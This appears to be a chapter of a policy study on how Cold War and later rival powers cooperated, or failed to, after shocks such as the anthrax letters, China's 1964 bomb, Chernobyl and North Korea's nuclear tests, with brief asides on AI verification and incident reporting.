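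### Iraq and Aum Shinrikyo

Iraq's biological programme was the kind of third-party danger Meselson had foreseen. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its biological weapons and admit inspectors, and both the Soviet Union and China voted in favour. The great powers thus imposed on Iraq the inspections they had left out of their own treaty. Iraq denied having had an offensive programme until July 1995, after inspectors had traced imports of laboratory supplies far beyond its hospitals' needs. It admitted that it had made weapons only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected that August.

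The exporting countries had acted earlier. According to the Australia Group, its members recognised in 1990 that they had to address the spread of biological weapons. Suspicion was enough to prompt them, as it had been for the nuclear exporters, and they went on to require licences for listed disease agents and for equipment that could produce them.

The effect of the licences is less clear. About ten years later, the Group said its chemical controls had clearly raised the cost of a weapons programme, but it only hoped its biological controls would do the same. One missed shipment matters more with biological weapons, because a laboratory can grow more of a living culture from a single sample, while a chemical weapons programme has to keep buying precursors.

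Iraq also helped revive the idea of inspections for everyone. In September 1991 the convention's members asked a group of experts to study verification, and in 1994 they agreed to negotiate a protocol that would add it to the treaty. Western governments also had the Soviet programme in mind, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to Iraq.

On 20 March 1995, as those negotiations were beginning, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. Investigators then learned that the cult had earlier attempted biological attacks, all of which had failed. No government was protecting the cult, and it had thousands of followers in Russia as well as in Japan. Washington and Moscow were therefore unlikely to find a better common enemy.

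Yet countries mostly responded on their own. Japan ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention within months. In 1996 the US Congress tightened the rules for transferring dangerous cultures between laboratories, partly because of an unrelated American case. The protocol negotiations went on for another six years without agreement. The protocol addressed cheating by governments rather than the terrorism people feared after the attack, and regular visits to declared facilities would probably not have uncovered a cult's hidden laboratory.

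### The anthrax letters and the failure of the protocol

By the spring of 2001 the chairman of the talks had drafted a complete text under which governments would declare certain facilities, receive visits and accept investigations after a complaint. In July the administration of George W. Bush rejected it. The administration said the draft would do little to deter countries seeking biological weapons and would put "national security and confidential business information at risk" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025).

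The first objection was serious, given how easily the Soviet Union had hidden weapons work among civilian and defensive research. The concern about national security is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. The United States had secret research on defences, some of which the *New York Times* revealed that September, and inspectors might have learned what the country could not protect against.

The business objection looks weaker. Chemical companies had helped to design the inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and two released staff to work on the details. But the drug industry's trade association opposed visits to its members' factories. Meselson, who took part in one round of the talks, says the association simply assumed visits would be harmful. When he later asked Roy Vagelos, who had run the drug company Merck, Vagelos said Merck would have welcomed inspections of its factories,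 because a drug's value lies in research, trials and marketing and hardly at all in how it is made. However, Vagelos would not have opened the research laboratories, and he was only one executive, speaking after the talks had collapsed.

Within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The public was frightened, the protocol negotiations had lasted more than six years, and a draft was ready. On 13 November Bush and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint statement on cooperation against bioterrorism. But at the convention's review conference in December, the United States proposed ending the protocol negotiations for good, although theories of shocks and policy windows would predict a breakthrough. The conference adjourned for a year, and when it resumed, the members settled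 for annual meetings.

The letters had made the danger seem greater but inspection less attractive. Washington now worried mainly about terrorists, whom the protocol was not designed to catch. It also began spending much more on defensive research, some of it secret, so it had more to hide from inspectors. The Australia Group was better suited to the new concern, and in June 2002 it tightened its biological controls and adopted formal licensing guidelines.

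The letters turned out not to be a third-party shock. By December 2001, Wampler was citing press reports that the powder closely resembled material from America's former weapons programme. In 2008 the FBI concluded that a scientist at the army's laboratory at Fort Detrick had sent the letters. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 an expert panel found that the scientific evidence alone did not prove where the material had come from.

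In the meantime, some officials and commentators had suspected Iraq. When Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council in February 2003 that Iraq was hiding biological weapons, he reminded its members of the anthrax letters. Inspectors found no such weapons after the invasion. The mistaken suspicion made the case for war easier to believe, though it did not cause the war.

### Resolution 1540 and the talks since

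In September 2003 Bush asked the Security Council to require every country to outlaw the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The five permanent members negotiated a text among themselves for months before showing it to the rest of the Council. The exposure of A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network in early 2004 made the talks more urgent. China objected to language on intercepting ships, and the sponsors removed it. On 28 April 2004 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, with Russia among its sponsors.

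The resolution forbids states to help terrorists and other non-state actors acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also obliges them to pass criminal laws, secure dangerous materials and control exports. In effect, the Council extended the approach of supplier guidelines to every country and made it binding. Several governments complained that fifteen states were legislating for the whole world. The permanent members gave up very little, since they already had most of the required laws and the resolution did not affect their own research. A committee reviews governments' reports but does not carry out inspections.

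Several shocks together led to the resolution. The September 2001 attacks, the anthrax letters and Khan's network had all exposed the same gap in the law, and the rivals could close it in a way that put the burden on other countries. Meselson has promoted a more demanding treaty, which the great powers have not taken up. It would let national courts try anyone who orders the use of biological weapons, including foreign officials other than serving heads of state.

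The convention had 189 members by May 2025, according to *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025), but it still had no inspectorate. Members can consult one another about suspicions, and since 2006 a small support unit has helped them. The UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged use under a procedure that the Security Council endorsed in 1988, after the gas attacks of the Iran–Iraq war. In 2022 Russia used the treaty's complaint procedure to accuse the United States of running military biological programmes in Ukraine, an accusation Washington denied. Only China joined Russia in voting for a Security Council investigation.

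Later that year the members nevertheless put verification back on their agenda and set up a working group on strengthening the convention, giving it until the end of 2025. In December 2024 the group failed to agree even on new bodies to review scientific advances and promote technical cooperation, both much easier subjects than inspection. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI-based verification system. The working group decides by consensus, so any such system would need the consent of Russia and China. The next review conference is due no later than 2027.

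## Soviet-American responses to China's bomb, South Africa's test site and Chernobyl

The United States and the Soviet Union were discussing other countries' nuclear programmes more than a decade before India's test. China's programme alarmed Washington in the early 1960s, but the two powers failed to act together against it. In 1977 they cooperated to a limited extent over a suspected nuclear test site in South Africa. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 is only a comparison case because it happened inside the Soviet Union, but it led to a formal agreement faster than either of the others.

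### Kennedy's approach to Khrushchev

President John F. Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test might be the worst event of the 1960s, one of his advisers recalled. He first raised the problem with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at their Vienna summit in June 1961, but Khrushchev showed no interest. China and the Soviet Union were falling out, however. Soviet nuclear aid to China had begun to break down in 1959, before Moscow delivered a promised sample bomb. From August 1962 the Soviet Union responded favourably to American proposals for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. For these reasons Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, consider Kennedy's hope of Soviet help reasonable, even though he was unlikely to get it.

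In January 1963 Kennedy told his National Security Council that the main purpose of the test ban talks with Moscow was to stop or delay a Chinese bomb. The diplomat Averell Harriman then suggested a bargain covering both China and West Germany, since the Soviet Union feared a nuclear-armed West Germany much as the United States feared a nuclear-armed China. Harriman wrote that the two powers could together make China stop, "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary".

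West Germany was also the main obstacle to such a bargain. The United States was promoting a multilateral force, a fleet of nuclear missiles under NATO control that would give West Germany and other allies a role in decisions about nuclear weapons. In May 1963 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, proposed a private exchange on China to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who responded by complaining about the force. A Pentagon paper the next month outlined joint steps against China, from political persuasion to Soviet-American air strikes. It argued that Moscow would never take part unless Washington dropped the force or changed it substantially. Kennedy asked his cabinet about giving up the force, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected that the allies were too deeply involved.

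Harriman went to Moscow that July to negotiate the test ban. Kennedy instructed him to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme himself or accept American action. The National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) adds that American officials had considered arranging an "accidental" bombing with Moscow. Khrushchev would not discuss any of it. He played down the quarrel with China and said the bomb would make the Chinese more restrained, because countries without it shouted the loudest. He also could not agree to isolate China while France, an American ally, refused to join the test ban.

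Moscow did want to put political pressure on China. Harriman theorized in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that Khrushchev hoped to get as many countries as possible to join the test ban, so that China would be isolated in front of the developing countries whose support both communist powers wanted. He thought this was still too uncertain to act on. If he was right, Khrushchev was willing to embarrass China through a treaty but not to join the Americans in threatening it.

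Khrushchev's remarks are weak evidence of what he thought about a Chinese bomb. A Chinese delegation led by Deng Xiaoping had just broken off bitter talks in Moscow, and some of Khrushchev's colleagues were dismayed by the quarrel. He could hardly have discussed an attack on a communist country with an American envoy, however worried he was.

### The test of October 1964

After the rebuff, American officials considered acting without Moscow. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, came to Washington and proposed commando raids on Chinese nuclear sites. Kennedy asked whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. By December the American military chiefs had a plan for conventional bombing and wanted to study a nuclear attack as well.

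Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, had meanwhile been arguing that a nuclear China would remain cautious because it could not retaliate against an American strike. In April 1964 he concluded that an attack would delay China's program by perhaps four or five years. It might also miss sites that American intelligence had not found, and China might retaliate against Taiwan. That September Lyndon Johnson, president since Kennedy's assassination, agreed with his advisers that the United States should not make an unprovoked attack alone, but they still wanted to ask Moscow about joint action. Bundy approached Dobrynin again ten days later, but Dobrynin seemed to take a Chinese bomb for granted and said it had no importance against either superpower.

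China tested its first bomb on 16 October. American analysts had expected it to contain plutonium, probably from a reactor they believed was at Baotou, but Baotou had no such reactor. The bomb contained enriched uranium, and the enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which they had thought was behind schedule, was already working. Even if Khrushchev had agreed to a joint attack in 1963, the attackers might have concentrated on the wrong plant.

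From September 1962, the United States also ran a partly secret publicity campaign to reduce the fear that a Chinese test would cause in Asia. Burr and Richelson (2001) report in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* that the CIA was to prepare articles that foreign newspapers could print without revealing their source. Officials hoped that people would ask why the test had taken China so long. Most countries reacted calmly, though Taiwan did not. A government that expects a shock can influence how much alarm it causes, so it is hard to judge in advance how much diplomatic pressure an event will create.

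### China, West Germany and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

After China's test, President Johnson asked the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, led by former deputy defence secretary Roswell Gilpatric, to study how to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In January 1965 the committee warned him that the world was approaching "a point of no return". The test had put particular pressure on India and Japan. If either built a bomb, the committee expected Pakistan, Israel, Egypt and eventually West Germany to consider building one too.

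The committee called for a worldwide treaty and for joint or parallel action with Moscow. It wanted Washington to pursue the treaty without waiting for a decision on NATO's nuclear force. But its members disagreed about how to keep West Germany from building its own weapons. Some believed that only a shared force would do so, while others thought that closer consultation within NATO would be enough. The U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on the report records that the White House kept it from public discussion because Rusk had doubts about its recommendations.

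The Soviet objection to the shared nuclear force did not change after China's test. PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (2025), a history from a Russian research institute, traces part of the background to 1954, when Washington began stationing nuclear bombs in European countries, including West Germany. Moscow feared that a shared force would be the next step towards a German bomb. According to Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*, politicians and diplomats in both East and West wanted the treaty to rule out a German bomb.

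The American draft treaty of August 1965 still left room for some kind of shared NATO force, which the Soviet draft ruled out a month later. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study from an American defence research centre, describes how the two governments settled the question from 1964 to 1966. In the final wording, nuclear states promised not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. This excluded a force that West Germany might one day control, but the United States could keep weapons in Europe under its own control and consult its allies about them. The two powers presented identical drafts in August 1967, and the treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968.

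China's test probably influenced American priorities more than Soviet ones. It gave opponents of proliferation in Washington a stronger argument, and the Gilpatric report shows how they used it. Washington could give up the shared force more easily because the plan was already failing. France was hostile, Britain was unenthusiastic, and in December 1964 Johnson had stopped pressing the allies to accept it. Moscow got the concession Dobrynin had asked for seventeen months before the test, which fits the supplier game's prediction that if only one rival reassesses the danger, any agreement will include a concession to the other.

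This evidence supports Nuti's emphasis on West Germany more than Coe and Vaynman's emphasis on unruly allies. Still, China may have influenced Moscow well before the test. The Soviet Union had helped the Chinese programme and lost control of the result, which gave Soviet leaders a reason to oppose proliferation. The test's effect in Moscow is hard to isolate because Khrushchev fell from power two days earlier, and the Gilpatric committee saw the new leadership as an opportunity in its own right.

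The superpowers would probably still have negotiated a treaty without China's test, perhaps a few years later, but they probably would not have had one without an agreement on West Germany.

The treaty did nothing to restrain China, whose test had caused the alarm. As *The Nuclear Club* explains, it set the cutoff for recognised nuclear states at the start of 1967, which meant China was included. China still denounced the treaty as a superpower monopoly and joined only in 1992. India refused to sign, partly because of China. American officials also saw a loophole, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). A country could legally come close to making a bomb, then withdraw from the treaty and finish it quickly.

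### The test site in the Kalahari

In August 1977, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Jimmy Carter that South Africa was preparing to test a nuclear weapon in the Kalahari Desert. The National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa’s Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023) reports that he asked for "energetic efforts" to stop it. Moscow also warned Britain, France and West Germany. The site had two shafts, each about 750 feet deep, according to History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*.

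In the usual account, a Soviet satellite found South Africa's test site in early July, and Moscow told Washington about it a month later. Bidgood and Potter, in *Cold War Lessons for Contemporary U.S.-Russian Nonproliferation Cooperation*, cast doubt on part of this. An American satellite photographed the site on 4 July, at about the same time as the Soviet one, but it is unclear when American analysts studied the pictures or why they looked there. The Soviet Union may also have had a spy in South Africa, whom the warning would have put at risk.

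On 10 August 1977, Warren Christopher, the acting secretary of state, drafted a reply to Moscow stating that Washington had no evidence of a South African weapon or planned test (Christopher 1977, *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa*). He asked for the site's coordinates, size and layout, presumably so that American satellites could look more closely. He also complained that Moscow had issued a press statement at the same time as its private warning, whereas Washington had not gone public when it raised sensitive questions with Moscow.

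Four days later, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told the French foreign minister that American intelligence had confirmed a site with many features of an underground test facility. In his message, the U.S. Department of State's *South African Nuclear Test Issue* (1977), he called the United States and France the two most important suppliers of nuclear equipment and materials to South Africa. France was building South Africa's first nuclear power station. Vance proposed that the two governments jointly request an inspection, perhaps including Canada or the International Atomic Energy Agency to make the findings more credible. Meanwhile, Washington asked Moscow to refrain for a week from any action that might interfere.

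South Africa first answered that its nuclear programme was entirely peaceful, which reminded Vance of India's explanation in 1974. Washington then asked for three specific promises: that South Africa did not have or intend to develop nuclear explosives of any kind, that the Kalahari site was not for testing them, and that there would be no test anywhere in the country. Carter announced on 23 August that South Africa had made these promises, but two months later its prime minister, John Vorster, denied promising Carter anything. No foreign inspection took place, but South Africa abandoned the planned test.

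The Soviet news agency TASS was meanwhile accusing the United States, Israel and NATO countries of helping South Africa to build the bomb. The accusations could win Moscow support among African governments, and a United Nations conference against apartheid was about to open in Lagos. They angered Washington, but may also have led it to act sooner. In a memorandum of 13 August, published by the National Security Archive, American officials urged immediate action. They feared that otherwise South Africa might test a bomb, or that other countries would take the matter to the Security Council and the situation would become uncontrollable. By 22 August, according to the U.S. Department of State's *South African Nuclear Issue* (1977), Washington was consulting all the governments TASS had named.

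Moscow was more restrained at the United Nations that September. The American ambassador James Leonard called the Soviet foreign minister's remarks on the subject "careful and moderate". In November, the Security Council imposed an arms embargo on South Africa and told countries not to help it make nuclear weapons. But the immediate cause was South Africa's crackdown on black political organisations in October.

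Bidgood and Potter conclude that both superpowers took risks to cooperate because they saw the same threat. Their explanation is persuasive for the sharing of intelligence. But the arrangement also suited Moscow, which had no friendship with South Africa to lose. The United States put pressure on South Africa's anti-communist government even though it wanted that government's help in Rhodesia and Namibia, as the theory of superpower collusion predicts. The two powers had also recently worked together elsewhere, including at the London suppliers' meetings.

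It is unclear how close South Africa was to a nuclear explosion. American officials did not think a test was imminent, and eight months later their intelligence agencies were still "far from certain what the South Africans are up to", according to the National Security Archive's *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures*. South African officials later said they had planned a rehearsal without the uranium core, because their enrichment plant had not yet produced enough material. If that is true, the pressure stopped a rehearsal and denied South Africa the use of a test site, but did not interrupt the most important work, enriching uranium.

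South Africa kept enriching uranium and had a usable device by the end of 1979. Richelson's *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb* notes that American intelligence had predicted in 1977 that outsiders could delay a South African bomb but not prevent it. South Africa built six weapons in the 1980s and was making a seventh when its government ended the programme and dismantled them. By then the Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving Angola, so the government had less reason to keep the weapons.

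Washington and Moscow shared a warning and pressured South Africa, although they never approached it jointly. They kept talking about proliferation afterwards, and their senior officials met about every six months for much of the Carter and Reagan presidencies, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

### Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat the next afternoon but told no other country. Radiation alarms went off at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant, more than 1,000 kilometres away, on the morning of 28 April. Soviet officials at first denied an accident. Soviet television did not broadcast a statement until that evening, more than two and a half days after the explosion, and it was only a few sentences long. Mikhail Gorbachev did not speak publicly about the accident until 14 May.

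No treaty had required the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines in 1985 on what to report when a radiation release crossed a border, but they were voluntary. In early May the leaders of the seven main Western economies criticised Moscow's silence and called for a convention on reporting accidents. Gorbachev proposed an early-warning system in his speech of 14 May. These events fit Kingdon's idea of a policy window well, because within three weeks of the accident the two sides were publicly asking for much the same thing and experts could start from existing guidelines.

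Government experts drafted two conventions in Vienna between 21 July and 15 August. Later in August, Soviet scientists gave foreign colleagues an unusually detailed account of the accident, though they put most of the blame on the operators and too little on the reactor's design. The conventions opened for signature on 26 September, and both superpowers signed them that day.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when a release of radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could endanger people in another country. The country where the accident happens must immediately tell the countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, what happened, when and where. It must then supply what it knows about the likely cause, the amount released, the weather and its own protective measures. Each member names a contact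 point that is available around the clock.

Under the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency, a country may ask others for help. A country that receives a request must promptly say whether it can help, but it does not have to agree and may ask for payment. The government requesting help normally directs the work on its own territory.

Many governments wanted the duty to notify to cover accidents with nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers refused because such reports could reveal where their weapons were and what had gone wrong with them. As a compromise, reporting these accidents was made voluntary, and the five recognised nuclear powers declared that they would do so. This let the superpowers accept a duty to report civilian reactor accidents while keeping information about their weapons secret. A week after the signing, an explosion crippled a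 Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles near Bermuda. Moscow told Washington within about a day, although the convention was not yet in force.

Countries agreed on notification much more easily than on limits on reactors because it required so little of them. A government sends a message only after an accident has happened, and Forsmark had shown that it could not hide a large one anyway. Neighbours can check compliance with their own radiation monitors, without sending inspectors into a plant. (An AI incident channel would lack this advantage, since a dangerous failure inside one company may leave no trace abroad.) Every country could also imagine needing a warning from another.

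Common limits on reactors would have required governments to agree on acceptable designs, let outsiders examine their plants and perhaps shut some of them. The burden would have fallen much more heavily on the Soviet Union, which relied on more than a dozen Chernobyl-type reactors for electricity, than on Western countries, which had no commercial reactors like them. Governments with large nuclear industries also wanted to keep safety decisions in their own hands.

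The Soviet Union made its remaining Chernobyl-type reactors safer without a treaty, by changing the fuel and speeding up the control rods. In 1988 it agreed to work with the United States on civilian reactor safety. The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. It sets general duties and relies on countries reviewing one another's reports, but it does not prescribe a reactor design or penalise a country for an unsafe one. Ukraine closed the last Chernobyl reactor in 2000 under an arrangement that included Western funding. Russia still runs several reactors of the same type.

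The notification convention is still in force, but a country that has an accident still decides whether to report it. In 2017, monitors across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium that probably came from a Russian nuclear complex in the southern Urals. The levels outside Russia were too low to be dangerous, so the Russian government may not have had a legal duty to warn anyone. But it denied that Russia was the source, and other countries again had to use their own measurements to work out what had happened.

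In these three cases, greater alarm did not reliably lead to more cooperation between the rivals. Washington was more alarmed about China than about South Africa, but by 1963 neither superpower could influence the Chinese programme without threats or force. In 1977 Western suppliers could put pressure on South Africa, and Moscow had little to lose if they did. After Chernobyl, the Soviet government controlled the source of the danger, and the United States mainly wanted it to promise a warning of any future accident.

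| Shock | Who was exposed | Who had influence over the source | What the rivals agreed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's bomb, 1964 | China's neighbours, including the Soviet Union, and American forces in Asia | Neither superpower, short of force | No action against China; a treaty in 1968 to stop other countries following | Treaty still in force; China joined in 1992 |
| Kalahari test site, 1977 | South Africa's neighbours | The United States and France, as suppliers | A shared warning and separate pressure on South Africa | Test abandoned, but a usable device existed by the end of 1979 |
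| Chernobyl, 1986 | The Soviet Union and much of Europe | The Soviet government | Conventions on notification and assistance | Both still in force |

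## The United States and China after nuclear tests and epidemics

China's first nuclear test worried Washington in 1964. By 1998 China was a recognised nuclear power and a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it joined the United States in responding when India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. Over the next two decades the two governments also faced North Korea's nuclear tests and two epidemics that began in China. They worked together fairly well after some of these events but badly after COVID-19, which did far more harm than the others.

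### India and Pakistan, 1998

India exploded nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 and 30 May. India's tests could easily have divided Washington and Beijing, because Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee wrote to President Bill Clinton that India had tested out of fear of China. Zou (1999), in *Chinese Perspectives on the South Asian Nuclear Tests*, describes this as an attempt to win Western sympathy. Zou was a Chinese army officer who worked on arms control, so he was hardly neutral. Vajpayee's argument failed at the time, and Secretary of State Madeleine Albright told China's foreign minister that she did not accept it.

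The foreign ministers of the Security Council's five permanent members met in Geneva on 4 June. The United States and China both wanted credit for the meeting. In *Remarks on Action Against Nuclear Proliferation in South Asia*, Clinton (1998) said the United States had called it, whereas Zou credits both countries. China chaired the meeting. Two days later the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1172, which condemned the tests, demanded that India and Pakistan carry out no more, and urged both to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions.

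On 27 June, during Clinton's visit to Beijing, the two governments issued a joint statement that repeated these demands. Each also declared a policy of preventing exports that could "in any way assist" Indian or Pakistani nuclear weapons or ballistic missiles, and promised to strengthen its export controls (Public Papers of the Presidents, *Joint Statement on South Asia*, 1998).

Much of what China promised was not new. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026) notes that China pledged in 1996 not to help nuclear facilities outside international safeguards and tightened its nuclear export policy in 1997. The promise on missiles mattered more, because China had sold missiles to Pakistan. China also announced that it would not resume nuclear tests, according to the Federation of American Scientists. This showed restraint, since India had just given China a reason to test.

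Neither document included penalties. The Council only encouraged states to stop harmful exports, and Russia's ambassador called economic sanctions unjustified, according to the United Nations' *Resolution 1172 (1998) Unanimously Adopted* (1998). The United States imposed sanctions because a 1994 law required it to. The Arms Control Association reported that Britain, China, France and Russia condemned the tests but imposed no sanctions.

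The common position soon weakened. India rejected the joint statement at once, complaining of a "hegemonistic mentality of a bygone era" (Government of India, 1998). That summer the American negotiator, Strobe Talbott, told India that Washington no longer insisted that it join the Non-Proliferation Treaty soon. The Diplomat's *Behind the Scenes of US Nuclear Diplomacy With India* (2024), which draws on Talbott's declassified papers, lists the four demands that remained: no more tests, no more production of bomb material, restraint in missiles and aircraft, and stricter export controls. Talbott failed to secure the main ones, but Clinton still visited India in March 2000 and relations improved greatly.

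The sanctions did not last either. Arms Control Association's *Waives Many Test-Related Sanctions on India, Pakistan* records that Clinton waived many of them from December 1998, citing both countries' moratoriums on testing and their promises about the test ban and exports. President George W. Bush lifted the rest on 22 September 2001, eleven days after the attacks on New York and Washington. Wagner explains in *Bush Waives Nuclear-Related Sanctions on India, Pakistan* that officials had already been preparing to lift the sanctions on India, and that Pakistan's help against terrorism decided the matter for both countries. In 2008 Washington obtained an exemption for India from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules.

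China did not fully keep its promise on missiles either. It made a more specific pledge in November 2000, but in September 2001 the United States penalised a Chinese company for supplying missile technology to Pakistan. China published the promised export controls in August 2002, while the two governments were preparing for a summit, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). American officials accept that the Chinese government itself no longer makes missile transfers. But Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, argued in 2017 that when a government fails to stop its companies for 20 years, "over time it becomes a choice." The United States was still sanctioning China-based suppliers of Pakistan's missile programme in 2024.

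Neither India nor Pakistan tested again in the next quarter-century. But India had announced its moratorium in May, before the ministers met in Geneva, so joint pressure explains little of this restraint. The American–Chinese effort also depended on unusually good relations at the time. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, by mistake according to Washington, and China suspended its arms control talks with the United States for about a year.

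### North Korea: the first test and the later sanctions

North Korea is a harder case for cooperation because it is China's only treaty ally. This makes it a good test of the theory of superpower collusion, which predicts that rivals restrain their own allies.

North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006, after giving China about 20 minutes' notice. China condemned the test in unusually harsh language, and on 14 October it voted with the United States for Resolution 1718. According to the *2018 Defense White Paper* (2018) from South Korea's Ministry of National Defense, the resolution imposed an embargo, cargo inspections, asset freezes and travel restrictions. China made sure the resolution did not authorise force, and said it would not stop North Korean ships at sea.

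China also brought North Korea back to six-country talks in Beijing. In February 2007 North Korea agreed to shut down its Yongbyon reactor in exchange for fuel oil, and it did so that July. The talks broke down over verification in late 2008, and North Korea tested again in May 2009. The Security Council then created a panel of experts to investigate sanctions violations.

The 2006 sanctions mainly covered weapons and luxury goods, but by 2016 and 2017 sanctions extended to the whole economy. The table lists the sanctions and the events that prompted them, based on Security Council Report's *DPRK Sanctions Fact Sheet* (2018) and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2024).

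| Event | Resolution | Days until adoption | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nuclear test, October 2006 | 1718 | 5 | Arms embargo, asset freezes, travel bans |
| Fourth test, January 2016 | 2270 | 56 | Ban on supplying aviation fuel |
| Fifth test, September 2016 | 2321 | 82 | Wider ban on mineral exports, limit on coal |
| Long-range missile launches, July 2017 | 2371 | 8 (from the second launch) | Ban on coal and iron exports |
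| Sixth test, September 2017 | 2375 | 8 | Ban on textile exports, limits on oil imports |
| Long-range missile launch, November 2017 | 2397 | 24 | Much lower limit on refined petroleum, workers abroad sent home |

The long delays in 2016 came from bargaining between Washington and Beijing, much of it over coal, North Korea's most valuable export, nearly all of which went to China. The resolution of March 2016 let coal sales continue if they supported ordinary people's livelihoods, an exception that proved very wide. In November the Security Council capped sales at 7.5 million tonnes or about $400 million a year, whichever was lower. In August 2017 it banned them altogether.

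China was willing to make North Korea much poorer, but not to risk its collapse by cutting off its crude oil. In September 2017 the UN Security Council capped North Korea's imports of refined petroleum at 2 million barrels a year, and in December it lowered the cap to 500,000. Kazinform's *UN Security Council unanimously adopts new sanctions against North Korea* puts the total reduction at 89 percent, which implies earlier imports of about 4.5 million barrels. But the Council left crude oil "at the current levels", according to United Nations' *Security Council Tightens Sanctions on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2017). Most of that crude reaches North Korea through a pipeline from China. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, gives the figure for crude as 4 million barrels a year.

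### Why China would go only so far

China had good reasons to want North Korea's nuclear tests stopped. The test site is close enough to the border for explosions to shake Chinese towns. Each test also gave the United States a reason to strengthen its forces in the region, and South Korea and Japan a reason to consider nuclear weapons of their own. In 2016 Washington and Seoul agreed to place an American missile defence system in South Korea, and China objected that its radar could reach into Chinese territory.

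A collapse of the North Korean government would have been worse for China than another test. Refugees would have crossed the border, nobody would have been sure who controlled the nuclear weapons, and a unified Korea allied to the United States might have bordered China. The United States faced few of these risks, so it could favour sanctions severe enough to threaten the government's survival, while China wanted them only severe enough to bring North Korea to negotiations.

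In the supplier game, a less exposed rival holds back only in return for a concession or under a threat. The events of 2017 fit that pattern. A missile able to reach American cities was a much bigger change for the United States than for China, which had long been within North Korea's range. Yet China accepted its strictest sanctions on North Korea after such launches. That year President Donald Trump threatened North Korea with war, and his Treasury cut a Chinese bank off from the American financial system for handling North Korean money. China probably voted for the sanctions partly to prevent an American attack and further penalties on Chinese companies, much as Russia had acted over Syria in 2013.

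The evidence therefore only partly supports the superpower collusion theory. China restrained its ally at real cost to Chinese companies, but it went furthest when American pressure was strongest.

### From enforcement to the end of the expert panel

Enforcement weakened in 2018, when Trump and North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, began meeting and the danger of war receded. In July the United States reported that North Korea had already exceeded the year's limit on refined petroleum by transferring fuel between ships at sea, and asked the Council's sanctions committee to halt further deliveries. China and Russia blocked the request, since the committee decides by consensus and any member can delay a decision for months. Many other governments did little. By August 2018, 110 governments had reported on how they were carrying out the March 2016 resolution, but only 60 had done so for the December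 2017 resolution, more than seven months after its adoption.

In May 2022, after North Korea had resumed long-range missile launches, the United States proposed lowering the limits on the country's oil imports to 3 million barrels of crude and 375,000 of refined petroleum. China and Russia vetoed the proposal. Similar launches had led to two unanimous resolutions in 2017. By 2022, American relations with both countries were much worse, Russia was at war in Ukraine, Washington was not threatening to attack North Korea, and the missiles were no longer new. The launches alone therefore did not determine the response, but we cannot tell from this comparison which of these changes mattered most.

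On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* reports that the Russian ambassador called the panel a weapon of the West. The American representative said Russia vetoed the renewal because the panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations. South Korea's representative compared the veto to destroying a security camera "to avoid being caught red-handed." Russia was by then buying North Korean ammunition and missiles for its war.

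China's representative argued that sanctions were "not an end in itself", had raised tensions and had harmed ordinary North Koreans. He wanted the Council to consider easing them. By abstaining, China avoided responsibility for ending the panel and lost nothing it valued. The sanctions and the committee remained, but the UN no longer had independent investigators to document violations. Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* reports that the United States began looking for a replacement. That October, the United States and ten partners set up a monitoring team outside the UN, which neither China nor Russia joined.

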